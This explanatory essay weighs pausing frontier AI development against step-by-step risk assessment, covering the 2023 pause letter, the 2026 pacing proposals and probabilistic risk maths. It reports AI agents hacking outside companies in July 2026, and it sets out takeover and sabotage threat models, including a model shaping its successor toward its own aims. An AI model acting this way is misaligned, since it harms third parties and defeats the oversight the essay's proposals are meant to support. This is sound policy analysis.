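# Should AI development be paused until its risks are known? Moratorium and step-by-step risk assessment compared

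## The 2023 pause letter and the debate since

The debate is over whether companies should stop developing the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems until their risks are known. Supporters of a pause argue that nobody should build a system its makers cannot predict or control when the possible harms include mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Opponents argue that people learn the risks of a complex technology mostly by building, testing and correcting it in stages, so a pause would also prevent much of that learning. An open letter brought the question to the public in March 2023. By the end of 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies, the US president and several members of Congress had taken positions on it.

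The systems in dispute are mostly large language models, which write text and computer code and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. A developer starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, shows it a vast amount of text, and lets an automatic procedure adjust the numbers until the network predicts that text well, so no programmer writes out the model's behaviour line by line. This process is called a training run, and its first and most expensive stage is called pretraining. Compute is the computing power that a run uses, measured in arithmetic operations. A bill now before the US Congress sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4, the model at the centre of the 2023 letter, stopped being one long ago.

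A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. For example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave GPT-4 a simulated bar exam, which it passed, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Other evaluations test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers. Throughout the dispute, it matters that a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before starting it, but finds out what the model can do only by testing it during or after training. A limit on compute can therefore prevent a system from being built, while a limit on capability can be applied only once there is a system to test.

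### What the letter proposed

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned on large-scale technological risks since 2014, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the important developers. Governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not arrange the pause quickly. The institute argued that companies were racing to build systems that nobody, not even their creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". OpenAI had itself written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit how fast their compute grew, and the signatories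 argued that this point had been reached.

In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published within days of the letter, the Future of Life Institute explained that it did not mean to halt AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market. Its request applied only to the very few companies able to train models more powerful than GPT-4. Work on making existing systems more accurate and transparent was to continue, and to replace the race to build larger models. The threshold "more powerful than GPT-4" was imprecise, because a model's power has no standard unit and OpenAI had not published how much compute GPT-4 had taken. The institute answered that most researchers regard total compute as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above a set amount, but it did not specify the amount.

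Institute staff wrote the text in consultation with outside experts, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign. They included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory and one of the few places that would have had to stop work. The list had 27,565 names in early May 2023 and more than 30,000 by September, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Outsiders had maliciously added some fake names early on, and the institute conceded that not every real signatory agreed with the whole text.

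During the six-month pause, companies and independent experts were to write and adopt a common set of safety protocols for designing advanced AI, with outsiders auditing the result. At the same time, developers were to help policymakers set up new regulators, track large pools of compute, mark AI-generated content, and assign liability for harm. The institute acknowledged in its FAQ that six months would not be enough for this. It hoped a shared pause would let rival companies coordinate, since each might privately want to slow down but fear losing ground by doing so alone. A policy brief followed in April with seven recommendations, none of which was a pause. The list in Stein-Perlman (2023), *FLI report*, starts with compulsory third-party audits and regulated access to computing power.

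The institute wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once people are "confident that their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable". It added that this confidence must be well justified and must grow with the size of a system's potential effects. This is a demanding test for resuming training, but it does not require a complete list of possible failures with a probability for each. People can become confident on incomplete evidence, and they can consider a risk manageable if they expect to contain it. Since the required confidence rises with the stakes, a modest system could go ahead on modest evidence.

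In a stricter phrase, the letter calls for shared protocols to ensure that systems following them are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Criminal courts use that standard, which falls short of certainty. The institute's footnote cites a precedent from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, whose AI principles require that AI systems not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". These two standards may not be the same, and the letter gives no way to choose between them, but both allow some remaining risk.

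The stronger reading came first from an opponent. In *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Bailey (2023) wrote that the institute's condition "amounts to a requirement for nearly perfect foresight". As evidence that nobody could ever meet it, he listed failed forecasts, from the mass famines that people expected in the 1970s to the collapse expected after peak oil. Campaigners have since made their own condition stricter. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work, until there is broad scientific consensus that this can happen safely and controllably, along with strong public support. Consensus among scientists is harder to reach than confidence, but it is still not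 a calculation, and "fully calculated" remains closer to a critic's paraphrase than to anything the signatories of 2023 wrote.

### The replies of 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who leads research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, declined to sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) granted that a six-month moratorium would be better than none but thought it far too short. He believed that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He argued that nobody knows how to make such a system care about people, and that one that didn't would use the world for other purposes and win any conflict with humans. Engineers can usually learn from early disasters, but he argued that nobody would survive the first one here. AI had taken more than sixty years to get from a proposal to its present abilities,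 and he guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long.

Based on that guess, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He also wanted a ceiling on compute that would fall as training methods improved, and a willingness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He did not ask anyone to calculate the risk first. He wrote that "we definitely can't calculate in advance what happens when", and he counted this as a reason to stop. Bailey had much the same doubt about human foresight but counted it as a reason to carry on by trial and error. Both men can be right about foresight, but they disagree about whether the first big error would be survivable.

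A second group of critics thought the institute was worried about the wrong harms. The letter's first reference was "Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In a statement that DAIR (2023), an AI research institute, published on 31 March, the four objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do and draws attention away from harms already under way. They listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without permission, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted laws that require developers to disclose training data and model designs and hold them accountable for their products' outputs.

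The four critics made their strongest point when they rejected the idea that society is on a fixed path where "our only choice is how fast to run". If they are right, an argument over whether to pause leaves out the more important choice of what to build and for whom. They went too far in claiming that the letter addressed none of the present harms. It recommended liability for damage and the marking of synthetic content, and they praised the second recommendation in their own statement. As the Future of Life Institute replied, the two lists of worries are also compatible. Like the people they were criticising, the four critics thought the companies that build tools should be responsible for making them safe.

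Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought a pause would be unworkable and harmful. They explained why in an online conversation that April, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. Ng did not see how competing laboratories and countries could agree to slow down. He thought a government ban would be even worse, because having officials hold back a technology they do not understand would be "really terrible innovation policy." He also argued that a better model than GPT-4 would help people in education and health care, and that a pause would delay this help. He saw only a tiny gain in return, because human-level AI was perhaps fifty years away and a six-month delay this early would change little.

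LeCun also argued that governments should regulate products, as they do with drugs and aircraft, but leave research alone, because research yields the knowledge that makes products safer. Opponents of a pause have used this distinction ever since. He said nobody can design seat belts for a car that does not exist. Early cars had poor brakes and no traffic signals, and people added safeguards step by step as the dangers became clear. When an audience member asked what would justify a pause, LeCun answered that if a small trial revealed real harm, the developer should stop that product, but research should continue. Ng wanted companies to release new systems in a contained way and widen access gradually. He also pointed out that a government can order a company to shut down its servers, whereas nobody can recall an escaped virus.

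All of this depends on harm appearing early, on a small scale, and in a form that people can reverse. It also depends on how far away human-level AI is, and Ng's forecast looks weaker now on that point. He saw no realistic risk of AI escaping human control for decades. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) recounts that in July 2026, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on a computer without step-by-step instructions) hacked outside companies. That falls well short of the scenario Ng dismissed, in which a machine outwits billions of people trying to stop it. A defender of his view could say that the incident was the kind of limited, correctable harm he expected, but it came much sooner than decades.

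Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to the letter's lack of technical detail rather than to its concerns or the idea of a pause. Speaking at MIT in April 2023, he said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", SiliconANGLE reported. He also disclosed that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4 at the time, so by his account the company with the clearest lead was not doing what the signatories wanted stopped. Business Insider quoted him agreeing with parts of the letter's thrust and noting that OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4 between the end of training and release. That delay came after training, whereas the signatories wanted the halt before it. Mitchell raised a related difficulty when she told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.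 Her objection was fair, and the institute's reply about compute answered it only in part.

### From the letter to late 2026

No pause followed. On 30 May 2023 the Future of Life Institute (2023) complained that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", and that competition had if anything grown more intense. The same day the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, among them Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. Fortune (2023) observed that the statement's 22 words offered little of the nuance Altman had found lacking in the pause letter. This brevity helps to explain the statement's support, because it committed signatories to no action and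 people who disagreed about a pause could still agree about the size of the danger.

The 2023 letter asked for a pause of some months on models above a certain level of power. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 applied to a kind of system instead and set no date. In July 2026, after the hacking incident, more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that urged the industry to slow the growth of capability, a milder request than a pause. According to Townhall, they warned in particular against a race toward AI systems that build their own successors without human involvement. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took up the theme in a September essay. Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, and Altman, who had criticised it, backed him within days, as did Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

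President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown almost at once. He told reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*), and he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he refused because he sees leadership in AI as a contest with China and wants as little regulation as possible in the way. Later that month, he and the leading developers agreed on a voluntary accord that admits third-party evaluators to the companies' laboratories but does not slow development.

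China's position is less clear. Bailey predicted in 2023 that Beijing would be unlikely to join a moratorium, and American opponents of a slowdown have relied on that assumption ever since. According to Garekar, the Chinese government pursues its own form of AI governance. That includes no offer to slow down, but it is weaker evidence that China would refuse a pause than an explicit rejection would be. The United States has not tested the assumption by offering to stop.

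In September, Congress was divided and inactive, and Garekar thought it was unlikely to pass significant legislation before a major incident. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, which changed those odds. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause on advanced development, a federal department for AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Two companion bills, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would stop work on systems that take more than 10^25 operations to train until a federal review process exists. Both bills are still in committee.

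AI company leaders have also called for limits. On 30 November Amodei argued that the US government should have the power to halt development temporarily on safety grounds. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported both appeals. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while continuing smaller internal research. Some critics of the AI race don't want to slow it. Townhall proposed in November that developers commit at least 75 percent of their computing power to serving users, so that less of it goes into AI that improves itself. Gebru and her colleagues, whose politics are very different,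 made a similar complaint that the direction of the work matters more than its speed.

### What the public and researchers want

In an October survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of US adults said AI is developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Slightly fewer than half gave the same weight to competing with China, which is the president's main reason for refusing a slowdown. YouGov polling in 2023 had already found 82% in favour of slowing AI development.

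Such answers do not show support for a pause. Someone who finds the pace too fast may want stricter rules or fewer lost jobs, and the wording of the question makes a large difference. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) led with the finding from its September poll that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Townhall cites a poll from the same month in which a majority favoured an immediate halt to superintelligence, a kind of system most people have no stake in today. The CBS News poll covered AI development in general, which includes products people use. The Townhall column also does not name the pollster, so its figure deserves less trust.

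Opinion is more divided on the danger itself than on the speed of AI development. In an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Asked about risks from the growth of AI, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Respondents split almost evenly on whether AI is good or bad for them personally.

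AI researchers are more evenly divided about speed than the public is. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change of speed would affect all projects equally. Roughly 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Only about a third chose slowing down, even though the assumption removed the fear of falling behind a rival, the objection Ng and Bailey had raised against the letter. The survey predates the events of 2026, so it is a poor guide to what the same researchers would answer now.

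## What a pause would stop and what would end it

People use "pause", "moratorium", "ban" and "pacing" loosely, and sometimes for the same proposal. Proposals differ in which activity stops, who has to stop, what triggers the stop, what permits a restart, and who decides whether the restart condition has been met.

A pause is a temporary stop to a named activity, with a stated end date or restart condition. A single company can pause, while a moratorium is a pause that an agreement or law imposes on a whole field. A ban has no restart condition and ends only if lawmakers repeal it. Representative Ansari wants a ban on superintelligence. The October 2025 statement used the word "prohibition", but its organisers attached a restart condition, so by these definitions they were asking for a moratorium.

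Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it. Amodei (2026) used the word this way in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) defines it more broadly, as controlling when AI above a given level of capability arrives, which makes a pause one form of pacing. The narrower definition is more useful because, under the broad one, two people can both favour pacing and still disagree about whether AI development should stop.

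A model goes through pretraining, further training, testing, use inside the company, release, and everyday use by customers, and a rule can stop any of these while the rest continue. The main proposals would not stop inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT exactly as they do today.

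Proposals differ just as much in their triggers. Some would take effect at once, and others only after a certain event. The think tank IFP wants pacing to work as an if-then rule. Regulators would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. They would wait until a company crossed a threshold before pushing it to move computing power and staff into spreading the use of existing AI or into safety work, so someone can support the rule and still oppose any slowdown today.

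### The main proposals side by side

PauseAI, a protest movement founded in May 2023, seeks an international pause on frontier development until developers have proven it safe, according to Longterm Wiki's *Pause AI*. In November 2025, staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, drafted a detailed treaty with a similar aim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

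The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would set an upper limit on training computation at a tenth of the one in the Sanders and Casar bills. That is below the roughly 4 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already on the market when they wrote, so the treaty would forbid companies to repeat some training runs they had already done. It would also restrict research into better training methods. Any collection of more than 16 top-end AI chips would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

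More than two dozen other researchers proposed in October 2026 to build the pause into the hardware. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the idea to Nautilus. Manufacturers would switch from chips that can train new frontier models to chips that can only run existing ones, while owners phased out the training chips they already had. Holliday spoke of a stop of "maybe 10 years". In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group put it at a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. Efficiency matters because better methods would let a developer do more with whatever training chips remain.

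| Proposal | What stops | Who must stop | What triggers it | What permits a restart | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | Nothing further; the stop was to be immediate | At least six months, shared safety protocols, and justified confidence that risks are manageable | The laboratories, or governments if they did not act quickly |
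| PauseAI | Frontier AI development | Developers in all countries | An international agreement | Proof of safety | Governments acting together |
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 operations, and research leading toward superintelligence | All countries, led by the US and China | The agreement taking effect | Superintelligence can be developed safely, "potentially decades" | An executive council that starts with the US and China |
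| Pause by chip design | Production of chips that can train frontier models | Chip makers, then frontier developers | The US and China both wanting a pause they can verify | About ten years | The governments that control the chip supply chain |
| Amodei's plan | Nothing outright; capability grows more slowly | Anthropic first, then companies in democracies, then other countries | AI speeding up AI research, and the July 2026 hacking incident | No restart needed; companies take "adequate time" for safety | Companies and outside evaluators, with governments for the later steps |

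The two most detailed plans for a full stop both depend on the United States and China. Holliday told Nautilus that his group studied only the case in which both countries want to pause, provided each can be confident that the other is pausing too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

### Amodei's three steps

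Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend the time on safety.

Amodei calls his first step "embedded evaluators". Every frontier company would give an outside team, such as the testing organisation METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The team would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compares this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators would not slow development by themselves, but without them nobody outside a company could tell whether it was keeping a promise to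 slow down.

The next step is democratic coordination, in which frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei warns that some of this coordination is legally difficult and will need government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants companies to set standards voluntarily in the meantime, since passing laws takes time. The last step is global coordination, in which democratic governments would try to reach mutually verifiable agreements with authoritarian ones. The steps need not happen strictly in this order.

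Only the second step contains a limit on speed, and in September Amodei gave no figure for it. He was more specific on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which set out five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them. Companies would assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, not just when they release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next ones, except for safety work. Regulators would also block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei proposed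 no values for these thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period of its own, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require.

Regulators could thus pause a particular training run, but Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. If every country stopped together, only the first reason would no longer apply. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that bound everyone. Amodei's answer would show whether he objects to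 any pause or only to pausing while others continue.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's role rather than to the pace he proposed. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all. This was a fair objection to the September plan, in which companies would act first, but it has less force against the November plan, in which Amodei wants an agency to set the thresholds and the law to require compliance.

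### The AI Futures Project's four options

The AI Futures Project published its proposals, which it called tentative, in August 2026, soon after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter from laboratory employees. The proposals mainly cover what the US government could require of American companies on its own. The project would start with the simplest option and move toward better but more demanding ones.

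The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company keeps for its own use. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their compute for inference for outside customers, which leaves none for training. The group thinks this would need almost no preparation and sees it as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume. A little progress would continue during the pause. Companies might generate training data for later use, and engineers would keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

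The next step would set minimum shares of compute for certain uses. In the group's example, a company must use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Companies would also agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data, since either would let compute used to serve customers contribute to training. Townhall's 75% minimum is nearly the same rule, though it was meant as an alternative to pacing.

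The safety share is harder to police, because much research improves both safety and capability. The group would make companies publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its rivals. But companies might keep their best methods out of any experiment they had to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant. The group would therefore start the safety minimum at about 5% and raise it once the rules worked.

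In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models the options mathematically. In the paper's scenario, a company at full speed spends half its compute on capability research and must quadruple that compute to double the speed of research. Under such a rule, cutting the share from 50% to 5% would slow research to about a third of its former speed, other things being equal, which makes the rule a milder form of pacing than the tenfold cut suggests.

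Instead of minimum shares, the government could impose a lag. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public might then have a new model before the company's researchers could use it to work on a successor. The lag would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own aims. It would matter most if AI research was rapidly speeding itself up. The group hopes that people who doubt this will happen would still accept the rule, because they expect it to be a small burden.

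The most ambitious option is to limit the risk itself. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the danger of each company's operations over a coming period. The government would average their estimates and require each company to stay below a limit, such as a 1% existential risk per month. AI Futures uses "existential risk" to mean irreversible AI takeover, possibly with extinction. A company could go faster when it had a strong safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It would also have a reason to choose safer methods even if they cost more.

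The 1% monthly limit, which the group itself calls "enormously high", comes from a worked example with three frontier companies. The group supposes that at full speed it would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates programming to AI that beats top human experts at almost every mental task. It puts the chance of an AI takeover on that path at 75%, and thinks regulation could bring this down to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months accumulate a risk of about 42%, close to the group's 40%. Over 30 months, the total would be about 60%. A monthly limit caps the total only if somebody also limits the number of months or lowers the limit over time.

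The group would start pacing aggressively roughly when AI fully automates programming. Its members' median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether aggressive pacing would already be worthwhile today, but all favour trying out a moderate version now. In November the group published another post on the subject, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

### Restarting on a date, after a task, or on proof

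A pause can end on a set date, when a piece of work is finished, or when safety is proven. The 2023 letter combined versions of all three: a minimum of six months, shared safety protocols to be written, and justified confidence, which is a weaker standard than proof. If the six months had passed and the protocols had been written but experts were still unconvinced, people could have read the letter as either allowing development to resume or requiring the pause to continue.

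Companies can plan around a pause that ends on a set date, and nobody has to certify anything. But training resumes on that date even if researchers have learned nothing. If the pause ends when a piece of work is finished, the restart depends on what people did with the time. The Sanders and Casar bills take this approach by waiting for a federal review process. Congress could meet that condition by setting up a bad process, but the condition is at least within someone's power to meet.

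Nobody can promise that a pause lasting until AI is proven safe would ever end. Even a much weaker condition could take a long time to meet. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced AI model would by itself carry about 57 times the permitted monthly risk, so safety research would have to halve the risk about 5.8 times. This would take at least 17.2 months if a company put all its compute into safety research and the research was as productive as Gan assumes. It would take about 34 months if the research was half as productive, more than 14 years at a tenth of the productivity, and forever if the research yielded nothing. Gan fitted the numbers to the AI Futures Project's guesses, so the 17.2 months is only an illustration. The finding that halving the productivity doubles the wait depends much less on those guesses, but nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

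A demand for zero risk is worse still. Repeatedly halving a risk never eliminates it, so in this model even excellent research would never meet the demand. A pause can also prevent the research needed to end it. The AI Futures Project's first option would make companies spend all their compute on customers, leaving none for safety experiments. The group says it would like to allow some if regulators could tell them apart from other research. The same problem arises if the only convincing proof would come from testing a system that the pause forbids anyone to build.

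A pause meant to be temporary can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Scher and colleagues accept at least a very long wait, since they would hold back superintelligence until the critical problems of controlling it are solved. Their position is consistent, because a permanent stop is the right result if nobody ever finds a safe way to build such a system. Amodei rejects a pause but partly agrees with them, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. While this remains unknown, Scher and colleagues would keep development stopped until someone shows it is safe, whereas Amodei would let it continue, more slowly, until someone shows it is not.

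Legislators could avoid an accidental permanent ban by setting a review date, on which the deciding body must either renew the pause or let it lapse. They would have the same argument at every review, but the pause would last only as long as the body kept renewing it.

### Hard cases

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The halt was a pause by the definitions above, because a named activity stopped and then resumed. It was not a moratorium, because one company decided on it and only that company stopped. OpenAI described the overall effect as slowing the pace of scaling in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That description is also right, because the pause in one activity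 slowed the company as a whole while much of its other work continued.

The same announcement set more than one condition for restarting. OpenAI tied the two weeks to particular jobs, such as strengthening its training environments and extending its monitoring. It kept other work on hold until staff had moved it to systems that met new security requirements, which is also a task that can be finished. But it held back its largest planned run until it had "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model behaves as intended, and did not say how much evidence would be enough.

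A rule that only delays release lets a company keep training and use the unreleased model to build the next one, yet such rules are often mistaken for pacing. Amadori, who works at the campaign group ControlAI, objected for this reason to an earlier essay in which Amodei concentrated on deployment. Elon Musk suggested something like a release delay in September when he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Under the AI Futures Project's nine-month lag, customers could use the new model at once, but the company's own AI researchers would have to wait.

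ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also doesn't count release delays as pacing, because they don't slow the growth of capability. Such delays could still slow Chinese companies, though, even if American development continued at full speed, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. The article estimates that they are six to seven months behind American companies and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods.

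A compute cap that rises each year is pacing if it rises more slowly than training runs would otherwise grow. Gan cites an estimate that training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, or roughly quadrupled each year. If a government set the cap at the size of today's largest run and doubled it every year, companies could train with eight times today's compute after three years, instead of 64 times on that trend. If the cap quadrupled every year instead, it would not slow growth on that trend. If it started at a quarter of today's largest run and doubled every year, nobody could exceed today's size for two years, so it would begin as a pause on larger runs and then become pacing.

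Even a compute cap that never rises only slows capability gains, because developers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same compute. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as training, and Yudkowsky wanted a ceiling that falls as methods improve. Amodei prefers limits on capability to limits on compute, which avoids this problem but means acting only once there is a model to test.

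## What it means to calculate a risk fully

A proposal to pause AI development until its risks are known needs to explain what knowing them would involve. Engineers have a definite procedure called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which they list the ways a system could cause harm, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and combine the results. The US nuclear industry and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), have used PRA since the 1970s, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006).

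Engineers often lay out the scenarios as an event tree, which starts from one fault and branches wherever a safeguard either works or fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooling pipe in a chemical plant has a 1 in 100 chance of leaking in any year. The alarm fails in 1 leak out of 10, and the emergency pump fails in 1 out of 50. The tree then has four outcomes, and multiplying the probabilities along the branches gives the chance of each.

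| Alarm | Pump | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | 0.00882 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails | Works | 0.00098 | 1 | 0.00098 |
| Works | Fails | 0.00018 | 10 | 0.0018 |
| Fails | Fails | 0.00002 | 1,000 | 0.02 |

The four chances add up to 1 in 100, because every leak ends in one of these ways. The last column adds up to about 0.023 deaths a year, or one every 44 years on average. Almost 90% of that comes from the rarest outcome, which should happen once in 50,000 years, so nobody could check its probability by watching the plant. Engineers calculate it by measuring how often each part fails and assuming that the parts fail independently. But if the alarm and the pump share a power supply that is down 1% of the time, the worst outcome becomes about six times as likely.

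### Risk, uncertainty and scenarios nobody has listed

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, where people know the probabilities of possible events, and uncertainty, where they can list the events but cannot put probabilities on them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that with frontier AI, nobody can even list all the possible events.

They compare AI with medicine. When a company tests a new drug, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how to detect it, but not how often the drug causes it. An AI system helping someone build a biological weapon is a case of Knight's uncertainty, because people can describe it in outline but have no record from which to estimate how often it would happen. There may also be harms that nobody has thought of.

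Carpenter and colleagues use a simple insurance model to show where this causes trouble. The total loss up to time t is X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t), where N(t) is the number of harmful events by then and each Z is the loss from one of them. If the number of events and their sizes are independent, the expected loss is the expected number multiplied by the average size. An insurer can estimate both for house fires from past claims, but nobody can estimate either for a kind of event that has not been described.

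Under one proposal, some teams would write detailed catastrophe scenarios while separate teams of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. US law already requires something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Repeating this work uncovers scenarios that nobody had imagined, though it cannot show how many remain. It can also calm people down, since a frightening idea may look implausible once someone has to spell out every step.

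### What a clean test record can show

Developers can also run the whole system many times and count the failures. Suppose a model fails with an unknown probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. At any higher failure rate, n clean runs in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so a tester who sees them can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

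After 3,000 test runs without a failure, a model's true failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. If customers run the model a million times a day, it could fail 1,000 times a day. Lowering that upper limit to one failure a day would take 3 million clean runs, which is feasible when a computer can run and score the tests. Testing is much harder when the failure must never happen. Showing that fewer than one run in a billion ends in disaster would take 3 billion clean runs, under conditions realistic enough for the disaster to occur.

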